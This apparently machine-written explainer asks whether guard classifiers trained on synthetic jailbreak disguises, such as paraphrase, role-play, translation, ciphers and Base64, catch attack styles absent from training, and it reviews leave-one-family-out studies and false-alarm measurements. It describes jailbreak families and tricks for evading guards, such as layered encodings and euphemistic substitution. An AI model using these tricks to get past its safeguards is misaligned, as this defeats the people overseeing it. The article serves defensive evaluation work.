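# Do guard classifiers trained on synthetic attack transformations recognise unseen attack styles?

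## Guard classifiers and the synthetic disguises they are trained on

A guard classifier, or guard for short, is a model that labels the messages going into or coming out of another AI system as harmful or harmless. Companies put guards around their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, because training the models to refuse dangerous requests is not enough. Users keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get a model to answer a forbidden request. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards, counts an attack as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the protected model still produces something harmful.

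Developers train many guards on synthetic data, meaning text that a language model wrote for that purpose. Much of the work is disguising harmful requests. The developer has a model reword a request, translate it, set it inside a story or put it into code, then trains the guard to flag every version. How well the guard recognises disguises outside its training set depends on how it turns text into a decision and on exactly what data it was trained on.

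### Where a guard sits and when it blocks

An input classifier is a guard that reads the user's message before the protected model answers it, and an output classifier is one that reads the answer before the user gets it. The input classifier has to recognise the request through any disguise. The output classifier often has easier text to read, since a model that can decode a disguised question may well answer in plain prose. Attackers therefore ask for a disguised answer too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a guard that reads only the answer. The paper's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the message that prompted it.

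A developer can retrain the guard without changing the model it protects because the two are separate, as Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin point out in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small guard for Russian and English. For example, Anthropic staff rewrote the rules behind the biology guard on the Claude Fable 5 model, made new training data from them and retrained the guard, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When this guard flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing it outright.

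A guard produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. HiveTraceGuard-Pro is a small language model that gives a one-word verdict. The software takes whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" the model rates higher, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of "unsafe". An output classifier needs a running score, because chatbots show their answers while they are still writing them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's guards, describes an output classifier that estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the full answer is to turn out harmful. The answer stops once the estimate passes the threshold. In a test on about 10,000 attacks, harmful material got out before the answer was stopped in 1.17% of them.

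Setting a classifier's threshold means choosing between missing more attacks and raising more false alarms. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the system to flag at most 5% of single-turn questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Anthropic went further with the cybersecurity guards on Fable 5 and set the boundary well inside the region of probably harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin".

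### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages through an input classifier, which flags 90 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful items it flags, is 90%. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on training attacks and guards together, reports this measure for harmful prompts. The classifier's false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 2%. The other ten harmful messages reach the protected model. If the model refuses six of them and answers four, the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer out of the guarded system, is 4 of 100, or 4%.

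Recall measures the guard alone, while attack success rate also depends on the model behind it. A mediocre guard can show a low attack success rate if that model refuses often, so recall is the better first measure of what the guard has learned.

Recall in turn means little without the false positive rate, since a guard that flags everything has perfect recall. If the tester in the example lowers the threshold, the same guard might catch 97 harmful messages but flag 80 harmless ones. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to human attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Even small false positive rates matter because harmful requests are rare. If one message in a thousand is harmful, the guard in the example, at its original threshold, will flag 90 harmful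 and 1,998 harmless messages out of every 100,000, or about 22 false alarms for each real catch.

### Four ways to disguise a cake

A transformation changes the form of a request but keeps what it asks for. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guard in commercial use, treats form and content as separable. A language model is given examples of a new jailbreak technique and derives rewriting rules from them, such as using the archaic vocabulary and sentence structure of classical Chinese. The developers then apply those rules to plain requests that they had already labelled harmful or harmless.

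Transformations that work in the same way form a family. Four families come up often, and a request for a lemon cake recipe can illustrate all of them.

| Family | "How do I bake a lemon cake?" after the transformation |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | What steps would turn flour, eggs and some citrus into a sponge? |
| Role-play framing | You are a retired pastry chef. Your grandson asks how you made your lemon cake. Answer him in full. |
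| Translation | Comment fait-on un gâteau au citron ? |
| Cipher | Ipx ep J cblf b mfnpo dblf? (every letter moved one place along the alphabet) |

Paraphrases are easy to produce in bulk. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes making them by translating a prompt into Spanish and back, or by swapping words for synonyms. Role-play leaves the request readable but surrounds it with a reason to answer. Translation works as an attack because models get less safety training in some languages than in others; Wang and colleagues cite work that found weak spots in languages with little training text, such as Zulu. A cipher removes every familiar word, so both the guard and the protected model have to decode the text before its content can affect their response. The many cipher variants include the shifted alphabet above, Morse code, and Base64, a standard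 way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

The families also combine. A user can put the grandson's question into French and then encode the French in Base64.

### How Anthropic builds the training set

The method that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025 starts with a written list of rules, which they call a constitution. One part lists restricted content, which for their chemical-weapons guard covers obtaining, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemical agents. The other part, which is much longer, lists permitted content. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The permitted list also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as building a gun or planning an assassination, because this guard is meant only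 to detect chemical weapons. Robustness was more than 40% higher when Sharma and colleagues included training data generated from the permitted list, probably because a guard that better distinguishes harmless requests can catch more attacks at the same false positive rate.

Next, the developers generate the examples with a helpful-only language model, which is trained to be useful but not to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write them. The helpful-only model writes requests that span the categories in the rules, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. It still refuses occasionally, so another language model removes the refusals, which would otherwise be mislabelled examples in the training set.

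The developers then make altered copies of the requests and answers, a step known in machine learning as augmentation. Sharma and colleagues list these transformations as translation, paraphrase, changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation), rewriting in the style of known jailbreaks, and combinations of these. They withhold some details for security reasons.

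A separate pipeline produces more elaborate attacks by using a helpful-only model for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The developers give the model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden question from the synthetic data. It outlines a whole conversation in stages and then writes out each stage, producing long, multi-turn attacks. For balance, the developers add about as many harmless questions on dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. When they use this data, the attacks and harmless questions together make up less than 2% of the training set. They left it out for the chemical-weapons guard because, in early experiments, the harmless questions were so close to the restricted categories that they made the labels less clear. The disguised attacks that guard was trained on therefore came from the transformation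 step, so its results are a fairly direct test of what a guard can learn from transformations.

Outside contractors wrote the last part of the training data, a pool of harmless material that does not come from the rules. It is meant to keep the guard from flagging ordinary users.

The developers then fine-tune a language model, continuing its training on this one task. The input classifier receives each conversation inside fixed instructions that end with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was", which it learns to complete. The output classifier learns from every prefix of an answer. An answer of *T* tokens has a label *y*, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training adds up a penalty at each position *T′* from 1 to *T*, and the penalty grows with the distance between *y* and the predicted probability *p*(*y* = 1 | first *T′* tokens). Over the course of training,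 the prediction used in the penalty shifts from the score at the current position to the highest score so far. This matches real use, where the system cannot undo a decision to cut an answer off.

The input classifier is instructed to watch for substitutions, such as a cake recipe in which the cake obviously stands for mustard gas, but to treat an innocent cake recipe as harmless. The rule for ciphers has no such exception. The classifier must flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher, "regardless of the actual content", so a conversation counts as harmful even if the user explains the shifted alphabet and then uses it to ask for a lemon cake recipe. That may be sensible policy for a system facing people who want nerve agents, but it makes a flag on an enciphered message poor evidence that the classifier recognised the underlying request.

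Some other developers also disguise harmless examples. Oblakov and colleagues apply the same eight transformations to harmful and harmless examples. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a related precaution, pairing every risky example with a harmless one that shares its surface features. If only the harmful examples were disguised, the disguise alone would predict the label, and training would not push the guard to learn anything else. Balancing the examples does not fully solve the problem, though. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of harmless requests in plain Russian but 26.2% of harmless requests that looked as if someone had typed them with the wrong keyboard layout, even though its training set included that transformation.

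### Checking that the question is still the same

Rewriting a request to disguise it can change what it asks for. If a request for a cake is rewritten as a pastry chef's grandson asking how lemons grow, it no longer asks for a cake, and a test that counts it as a disguised cake request will measure recall incorrectly. Sharma and colleagues check for this by comparing answers instead of questions.

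They first put the plain question to a helpful-only model and collect five answers. A language model extracts the key phrases from each, sorts them by topic and merges the results into one checklist. For the cake, the checklist might include the proportions of flour and butter, the lemon zest, the oven temperature and the baking time. For the real questions, an answer typically covers between 8 and 18 topics. Then they put the disguised question to the helpful-only model and, if the reply is in code, use another model to turn it into plain English. To pass, the reply must cover at least max(2, ⌈α/4⌉) topics, where α is the average number that the plain answers cover and the brackets mean rounding up, and a language model must judge that this is enough. If the plain answers cover nine topics on average, the reply must cover at least three. They remove versions that fail from the test set.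 The attacks from automated red teaming go through a similar comparison before they enter the training data, because many had drifted so far from the question that training on them made the guard worse.

The check can pass a disguise that changes the question, because a reply that covers three topics out of nine may be answering a related question. Some human attackers later exploited this by rewording a question about a poison as one about extracting protein, which still scored points on the checklist. The check can also reject a disguise that preserves the question perfectly, such as a cipher, because the model has to decode it and still reason well enough to answer. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions under two such attacks, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The disguises that pass are therefore limited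 to those that one particular model could handle, and a more capable model will handle more.

Even without that filter, the training set could only include a sample of the possible disguises. Ten transformations, used up to three at a time with the order counting and no repeats, already make 820 different disguises, and attackers can also use transformations that the developers didn't pick. This leaves open how the guard handles disguises it wasn't trained on.

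## What makes an attack style unseen

Developers often report that a guard catches unseen attacks, but they mean different things by "unseen". *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), which describes a jailbreak detector called FrameShield, uses "out-of-distribution" for attacks that ask for something new. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) uses the same term for a separate set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that had not appeared in training. A guard could do well on both tests and still miss an attack written in cipher if it had never seen a cipher before.

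### Five degrees of novelty

Suppose the lemon cake recipe is off limits and a developer has trained a guard on disguised requests for it. A tester can make the test differ from the training data in five ways, ordered roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

| What is new | In the training data | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Lemon cake, in the story about the grandson | Onion soup, in the story about the grandson |
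| Variant | Lemon cake in a shifted alphabet or in Base64 | Lemon cake in Morse code |
| Combination | Lemon cake in French; lemon cake in Base64 | Lemon cake in French, then encoded in Base64 |
| Family | Paraphrases, role-play and translations | Any cipher |
| Data source | Disguises that the developer's language model wrote | Prompts from a public forum |

A new request in a familiar disguise tests whether the guard has merely memorised particular requests. FrameShield did only slightly worse in most cases when the attacks had goals absent from its calibration data. This doesn't show that a guard can recognise new disguises, because it could pass the same test by flagging every message that contains a familiar detail, such as a mention of a grandson.

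A new variant tests whether the guard can recognise an attack family from a few of its members. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a small guard to catch prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants to take over an AI application. With just 24 encoded or split-up attacks in its training data, the guard caught every test attack that used other encodings, phrases and ways of splitting. But in a separate test, it also flagged 91% of harmless encoded prompts. A guard can catch new variants without decoding them, because encoded text looks strange.

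Training can cover only a few of the possible combinations, so a guard in use will meet many new ones. How hard these are to catch depends on what stays visible. If Base64 is the outer layer, a guard that has learned to flag Base64 will catch the message without having to recognise the French underneath. In other cases the extra layer hides what the guard relies on. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read the internal activity of the protected model. One of them, working on Meta's Llama 3, caught 96.9% of the requests in one set of attacks, but only 0.7% when the same requests ended in a string of characters meant to break the model's safeguards. Even a guard that handles new combinations already knows each layer in them.

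Withholding a whole family is usually a harder test because the guard hasn't trained on any closely related disguises. Before Akhi added the 24 examples, the guard had not trained on any encoded attacks and caught 18.2% of them. It had not trained on attacks that split an instruction between two variables either, but it caught 88.1% of those. A guard that succeeds on a new family can't be relying only on a list of known disguises. It might still be flagging anything that looks odd, so the tester also needs harmless messages in the same disguise.

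A new data source changes the topics, authors, prompt lengths and mix of disguises at once. On the separate set in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta's Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 3.9%. Akhi's guard caught 22.2% of the human-written injections in a public dataset. Some testers leave out whole datasets because a good result on a new source suggests that the guard hasn't just learned the quirks of one collection. But a good result doesn't show that the guard can handle a new attack family, because the new collection may be full of familiar role-play. A bad result is also hard to interpret, since any of the changes could have caused it.

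### Leaving out one family at a time

In a leave-one-family-out test, the tester removes every example of one attack family from the training data, trains a guard on the rest and tests it on the missing family. The tester repeats this with a new guard for each family. The tester also can't use the missing family to make any other decision about the guard, such as when to stop training or where to set the threshold.

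The transfer gap is recall on families seen in training minus recall on the withheld family, at the same false positive rate. Some families are harder to detect than others even with training, so the cleanest comparison measures recall on the same family with and without it in the training data. If a guard catches 97% of enciphered attacks when its training data includes ciphers and 78% when it doesn't, both at a false positive rate of 1%, the transfer gap is 19 points. The guard then misses 220 of every 1,000 enciphered attacks instead of 30.

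In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) made this comparison for attacks on websites. A fast model reads every web request and sends suspicious ones to a slower, more careful reviewer. They withheld each of seven attack families from training, from the step that corrects the model's probabilities and from the setting of every threshold. One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folder that a website makes public. ModernBERT, a small language model, could send at most 5% of harmless requests to the reviewer. Within that limit, it sent nearly all the traversal attacks if it had trained on that family, and between 50% and 81% if it had not. The range comes from ten training runs, so a single run could have shown a gap of anywhere from about 20 to 50 percentage points.

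Recall on familiar attacks poorly predicts the size of the transfer gap. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) covers models that detect attacks on computer networks. Three of them each caught at least 99.9% of known attacks at a false positive rate of about 1%. On withheld families they caught an average of 76.2%, 40.2% and 25.8%, so their transfer gaps were about 24, 60 and 74 points. A small gap also doesn't show that a guard catches most unseen attacks. A guard that catches 40% of a family after training on it and 38% without that training has a gap of only 2 points, but misses most of the attacks either way.

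Testers often average a guard's results over attack families, which can hide a very low catch rate in one of them. If a guard catches 95% of the attacks in each of nine withheld families and 5% in the tenth, its average is 86%, but attackers will switch to the tenth once they find it. The Llama 3 detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught 74.2% of attacks on average over twelve families, but only 0.2% in the worst one. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a milder example, in which the same guard let through 3% of attempts from one automated attacker and 19% from another. The second attacker typically had 24 tries at each target, while the first had 720.

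Both recall figures in a transfer gap must be measured at the same false positive rate. Retraining a guard without one family shifts its scores, so the old threshold may flag more or fewer harmless messages than before. If the tester in the cipher example had measured the 97% at a false positive rate of 5% and the 78% at 1%, the stricter threshold could account for some or all of the 19-point gap, and the two figures alone wouldn't show how much. The effect can be large. On Llama 2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that recall on one attack family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

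The harmless messages used to set the threshold need to be realistic too. Tehabsim and colleagues used a tidy collection of written instructions to set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, the same detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was protecting.

### Five withheld types of jailbreak

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (October 2025), John Hawkins and colleagues applied the leave-one-family-out method to jailbreaks. They used 1,405 jailbreak prompts from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 78 from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), and 13,735 ordinary prompts. Their guard, a fine-tuned version of BERT (a small language model from 2018), was the best of the eight methods they tried. It caught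 98.3% of jailbreaks when every type was in the training data.

Only some of the jailbreak prompts were labelled by type, so Hawkins and colleagues trained additional BERT models on the labelled prompts and used those models to label the rest. They then picked five types with enough examples. For each type, they moved all its prompts into the test set and trained the guard on everything else.

| Withheld type | What the prompt does | Labelled prompts at the start | Recall when withheld |
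|---|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | Asks the model to play a part | 112 | 96% |
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful model | 38 | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to switch on a mode without restrictions | 22 | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Tells the model to act as if someone had already jailbroken it | 34 | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Gives a moral reason for breaking the rules | 10 | 92% |

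Hawkins and colleagues conclude that a guard is less likely to catch a jailbreak whose strategy differs more from the others. They base this on ethical appeal, which is the most distinct of the five types and had the lowest recall. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a single type whose recall was four points below the next lowest. They don't report a false positive rate for the withheld types, so the drop from 98.3% to 92% isn't a proper transfer gap, though their 99% accuracy, which also counts harmless prompts, suggests that false alarms were rare.

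The bigger problem is that the withheld types closely resembled types left in training. Hawkins and colleagues put superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking in one group, privilege escalation, and acknowledge that having two of them in training helped with the third. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which has its own scheme for classifying jailbreaks, also puts sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking together. Role-play isn't clearly separate from these either. Liu and colleagues found that 76 of their 78 prompts involved some kind of pretending, including most of those that claimed special privileges. Even with sudo mode withheld, a guard's training data still includes hundreds of prompts that tell a chatbot to become something without rules.

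The prompts also come from a few overlapping sources. Shen and colleagues gathered theirs from Reddit, Discord and a few websites and datasets, where users copied and adapted each other's work. Shen and colleagues then sorted the prompts by wording into 131 clusters. All 78 of Liu and colleagues' prompts came from JailbreakChat, a website that also supplied 79 of Shen and colleagues' prompts at around the same time, so the two collections probably share many prompts. Even a simple method based on word frequencies caught 95.7% of jailbreaks when its training data included every type. Many of the prompts are templates with an empty slot for the forbidden question, so the guard could only have recognised the jailbreak, not a harmful request.

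Labelling errors may have made the test easier still. The models that assigned the types were more than 80% accurate, but that does not show that they could recognise a rare type. Of at least 112 labelled prompts, at most 10 were ethical appeals, so a model that never used that label would have been over 90% accurate. Ethical appeals that the model missed would have stayed in the training data, and other prompts mislabelled as ethical appeals would have gone into the test set, where they would have resembled prompts the guard had trained on.

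Hawkins and colleagues left out attacks in languages other than English and attacks made of seemingly random characters, both of which change the text far more than a new persona does. Their results are good evidence that a guard can recognise a new kind of English jailbreak prompt from 2023 after training on others from the same communities, but much weaker evidence about whether it can recognise attacks written in a cipher or in Zulu if its training included neither.

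### How a withheld style gets back in

An "unseen" style can still be familiar to a classifier if its family overlaps with one used in training, which is a common problem. Testers often define a family by the tool that produced the attacks, but attacks from different tools can have similar wording or the same narrow goal. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a leave-one-family-out test in which a detector caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false positives. The attacks in all four families were designed to make a model reveal its system prompt, so the detector could have succeeded by learning to spot that one goal, which is much easier than learning to spot harmful requests in general.

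Shared templates are harder to notice, because the attacks inside them may be different. When Akhi split the data at random, the guard scored 100%, but 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three attack types from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Kisielewicz and colleagues found a more extreme case in a public collection of web attacks, where every attack sat inside the same bare request. A classifier given only the outline of each request, without the attack, separated harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly. After they moved the attacks into real web requests, the same classifier did no better than chance.

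A guard may also have been exposed to the withheld style before its developer started training it. Most guards start from a language model already trained on a large part of the internet, including pages about Morse code and perhaps the jailbreaks in the test. This exposure is useful in practice, but it means that "unseen" describes only the last stage of training. It is a problem for tests of newer models, but not for Hawkins and colleagues, since BERT is older than the jailbreaks they collected. Two commercial models that Kisielewicz and colleagues tested passed the test on at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family without any training on the task. However, the attacks were public and the models' training data is undisclosed, so it may include them. To check this, Kisielewicz and colleagues used attacks that came out after each model's release. One model passed on all nine of its attacks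 and the other on four out of five. These results are encouraging, but the samples are very small.

Some testers look for this kind of exposure by writing new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study of ten guards, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks. The guards may have trained on the benchmarks, though new prompts can also be harder. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger drop for a public detector from the company ProtectAI. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 1 on data that overlapped with public datasets and 0 on another benchmark. *GuardNet* treats this as a sign of memorisation. But the detector is built to find prompt injections, and the other benchmark consists of plain requests, half of them harmful, so the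 score of 0 may only reflect that mismatch.

The choice of threshold can leak information about the test even when the training data is clean. *GuardNet* ranks detectors by the best F1 score each reaches across many thresholds on the test prompts. In real use, nobody can tune a threshold to an attack that hasn't arrived yet. Information about the test's harmless prompts can also improve a detector's results. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a ProtectAI detector missed 14.1% of jailbreaks when its threshold was based on harmless prompts from the jailbreak dataset, and 94.7% when it was based on a different set of harmless prompts. Both thresholds aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, avoid the problem by choosing the threshold using only the attack methods they treat as known.

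## Harm concept, disguise list or suspicion of disguise

A guard that catches most attacks from a family withheld from training may have learned what makes a request harmful. It may instead have learned only that strange-looking messages are usually attacks, in which case it will also block harmless ones, such as a cake recipe in Morse code.

### Three rules a guard might learn

A disguised message is *x* = *T*(*q*), where *q* is the request and *T* is the transformation. In a plain message, *T* leaves *q* unchanged. The true label *h*(*q*) is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. It depends only on *q*, because a transformation by definition keeps what the request asks for. But the guard receives only *x*, so the rule it learns may depend on *q*, *T* or both. *S* is the set of transformations in the guard's training data.

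| Rule | When the guard flags *T*(*q*) | Result on a new transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm concept | When *q* is harmful, whatever *T* is | Flags only the harmful requests |
| Disguise list | When *T* belongs to *S* | Flags almost nothing |
| Suspicion of disguise | When *T* is any disguise at all | Flags almost everything |

In a subtler form of the disguise list, the guard may have learned to classify the underlying request correctly under every transformation in *S*. It then handles harmless messages in familiar disguises correctly but still fails on a new disguise.

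Real guards may mix these rules. One way to picture a mixture is as a score,

*s*(*x*) = *a* · harm(*x*) + *b* · match(*x*) + *c* · odd(*x*),

where harm(*x*) measures how harmful the readable content looks, match(*x*) how closely the form resembles a training disguise, and odd(*x*) how unusual the text is. The guard flags *x* when the score passes a threshold, and each pure rule is the case where one of the weights *a*, *b* and *c* swamps the others. The balance can differ between families, so a guard might understand French but merely distrust Base64. HiveTraceGuard-Pro behaves like a mixture, since it flagged about a quarter of harmless requests in the wrong keyboard layout but very few in plain Russian. A pure harm concept would give similar rates for both, and pure suspicion would flag nearly all the garbled ones.

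### Why recall can't settle it

Imagine three guards that treat plain text alike. Each flags 95% of plain harmful requests, 2% of plain harmless ones and 95% of attacks in familiar disguises. A tester now applies a transformation that none of them has trained on, with these invented results:

| What the guard learned | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
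| Disguise list | 95% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Harm concept | 95% | 2% | 90% | 3% |
| Suspicion of disguise | 95% | 2% | 92% | 85% |

Low recall on the new transformation identifies the guard that learned the disguise list, but the suspicious guard has the highest recall. The suspicious guard also has the smallest transfer gap, at 3 points, compared with 5 for the harm-concept guard and 85 for the disguise-list guard. Comparing the guards at the same false positive rate doesn't correct this ranking if the harmless messages are undisguised, because all three guards flag 2% of those.

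The tester therefore needs a crossed test, in which harmful and harmless requests both appear in plain form and disguised by the same transformation. Among the disguised messages, the flag rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones measures the effect of the request's harmfulness. This difference is 87 points for the harm concept, 8 for the disguise list and 7 for suspicion of disguise. Among the harmless messages, the disguised rate minus the plain rate measures the effect of the disguise alone. This difference is 83 points for suspicion of disguise, 1 for the harm concept and 0 for the disguise list.

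The plain messages serve as controls. The harmless ones show whether a guard raises false alarms only on disguised messages or on plain ones too. The harmful ones show whether a guard misses disguised attacks because of the disguise or because it never learned that the topic was dangerous.

Real guards can also tie on recall but differ in how often they flag harmless messages. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compares the guard it introduces, ARBITER, with AprielGuard on WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts in jailbreak style. Both caught about 96% of the harmful prompts, but AprielGuard flagged 31% of the harmless ones and ARBITER flagged 7.6%. ARBITER also flagged 4.8% of a different set of harmless prompts, which are plain but contain alarming words such as "kill", so disguise seems to add little to its false alarms. AprielGuard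 may be reacting to the disguise or may raise false alarms on plain text too, but the comparison has no plain-text figure for it.

Results on harmful prompts alone can still hint at what a guard reacts to. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for guards, PIGuard caught 90.0% of harmful prompts in a category labelled ASCII, presumably words drawn with keyboard characters. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, acting as a guard, caught 11.6%. On what appear to be prompts in languages with little training text, PIGuard caught only 16.6% and GPT-5.2 caught 88.8%. PIGuard is a small detector built for prompt injections, and it is unlikely to read drawn words better than GPT-5.2 does. It more likely reacts to the text's odd appearance, which ordinary sentences in another language don't have.

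The way to check whether a guard flags disguise itself is to measure its false alarms on disguised harmless prompts. *BELLS-O* reports these by how many disguises each prompt combines. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) describes a benchmark with a related design, which varies the severity of the harm and the sophistication of the attack separately. False alarm rates on disguised harmless prompts can differ widely between guards. *SelfGuard* (2026), which covers guards for prompts that combine text and images, reports results for four detectors on the same 218 harmless role-play prompts. The best detector flagged 6.9% and the worst 34.0%.

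### The argument that augmentation teaches only a list

Some researchers would expect a guard trained on transformed attacks to learn little about harm, because neural networks can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not outside it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere in the test pictures.

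For guards, the argument runs as follows:

1. The training data fit several rules equally well.
2. Training favours whichever rule is easiest to learn.
3. Recognising a disguise is often easier than judging a request.
4. So the guard learns to recognise the disguises in its training data and misses new ones.

If the developer disguises only harmful requests, the training data fit several rules, because all three rules in the first table label every disguised message correctly. This can also happen by accident when harmful and harmless examples come from different sources. *DARWIN* trained its guard on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of questions that sound more dangerous than they are. In WildJailbreak, 62% of the harmful training prompts are disguised, so jailbreak-style wording could help the guard predict the label whether or not it recognised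 the harm in the request.

There is good evidence that training favours easy rules. Geirhos and colleagues cite findings that the usual training method favours simple functions, and that once a simple feature predicts the label, the usual penalty for errors becomes too small to drive much further learning. But what counts as simple depends on the network's design and its earlier training. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, would have been unable to use position to tell stars from moons. "Easy" also has to be defined separately from whatever the network ends up learning, because otherwise the premise would be true by definition and would predict nothing.

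The claim that disguises are easier to recognise than harm is strong for some attack families and weak for others. A guard can spot Base64 from the characters alone, but judging an encoded chemistry request requires decoding it and knowing some chemistry. A good paraphrase has no such surface marker, so the easiest way to catch it may well be to understand the request. Role-play falls in between, because a phrase like "you are a retired pastry chef" is easy to spot but also common in harmless messages.

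Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They support the idea that the guard learns some shortcut, but that shortcut could be suspicion of disguise rather than a list of disguises. If the training set contains 50 disguises, flagging any unusual writing may be easier to learn than recognising each disguise. The argument therefore gives developers reason to worry about flagging harmless users as well as missing attacks.

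Geirhos and colleagues recommend that researchers not credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result just as well. By that rule, high recall on a withheld attack family doesn't show that a classifier has learned a concept of harm until someone has also tested it on harmless messages in the same disguise.

### Making harm easier to learn than disguise

One reply is that most guards begin as language models that can already tell a recipe from a threat in many languages, whereas the network that sorted stars from moons began with random settings. Training may only have to connect that knowledge to the label, which could make harm the easier rule to learn.

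Some results fit this. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, general-purpose models with a very simple prompt consistently beat specialised commercial guards. Sharma and colleagues found that a classifier worked better when its task was to complete a sentence than when it had to learn a new scoring layer. They suspect that completing a sentence lets the model use what it has already learned. They also got better results by starting from a raw language model than from one trained to be harmless. They attribute this to harmlessness training instilling its own idea of harm, under which all talk of explosives may count as dangerous even when the guard is supposed to detect only chemical weapons.

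This reply works only if the base model can decode the disguise and represents the hidden request in much the same way as the plain one. It must also decode quickly, because many guards give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. Even if it does all this, the base model also represents forms such as Base64 and role-play, and training could connect the label to those instead of to the meaning. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of BERT, which was trained on a great deal of text but still learned to pick the right side of an argument partly by whether the word "not" appeared. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity, which often flagged harmless prompts that kept the form of harmful ones.

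A more direct solution is to put harmless requests in the same disguises. If half of all messages are harmful, and so are half of the messages under each transformation, the guard can't use the transformation *T* to predict the label and has to use the underlying request *q*.

The best illustration comes from a chat model, not a guard. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built the WildJailbreak dataset in *WildTeaming at Scale* by collecting tricks from real chatbot conversations and having language models combine two to seven of them in each disguised prompt. They also disguised harmless requests, such as a question about prejudice against left-handed people that uses code words and tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. They then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of the dataset, along with the same ordinary training data. The first two columns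 of results give the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and the next two give the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Safety data added | Harmful, plain: answered | Harmful, disguised: answered | Harmless, plain: refused | Harmless, disguised: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
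| Disguised harmful and disguised harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Plain and disguised, harmful and harmless | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

The model trained only on disguised harmful requests learned to treat disguise as a sign of harm. It refused 54.8% of disguised harmless requests but answered about a third of plain harmful ones. Adding disguised harmless requests to the training data cut refusals of such requests to 2.8% and raised the success rate of disguised attacks by only 1.5 percentage points.

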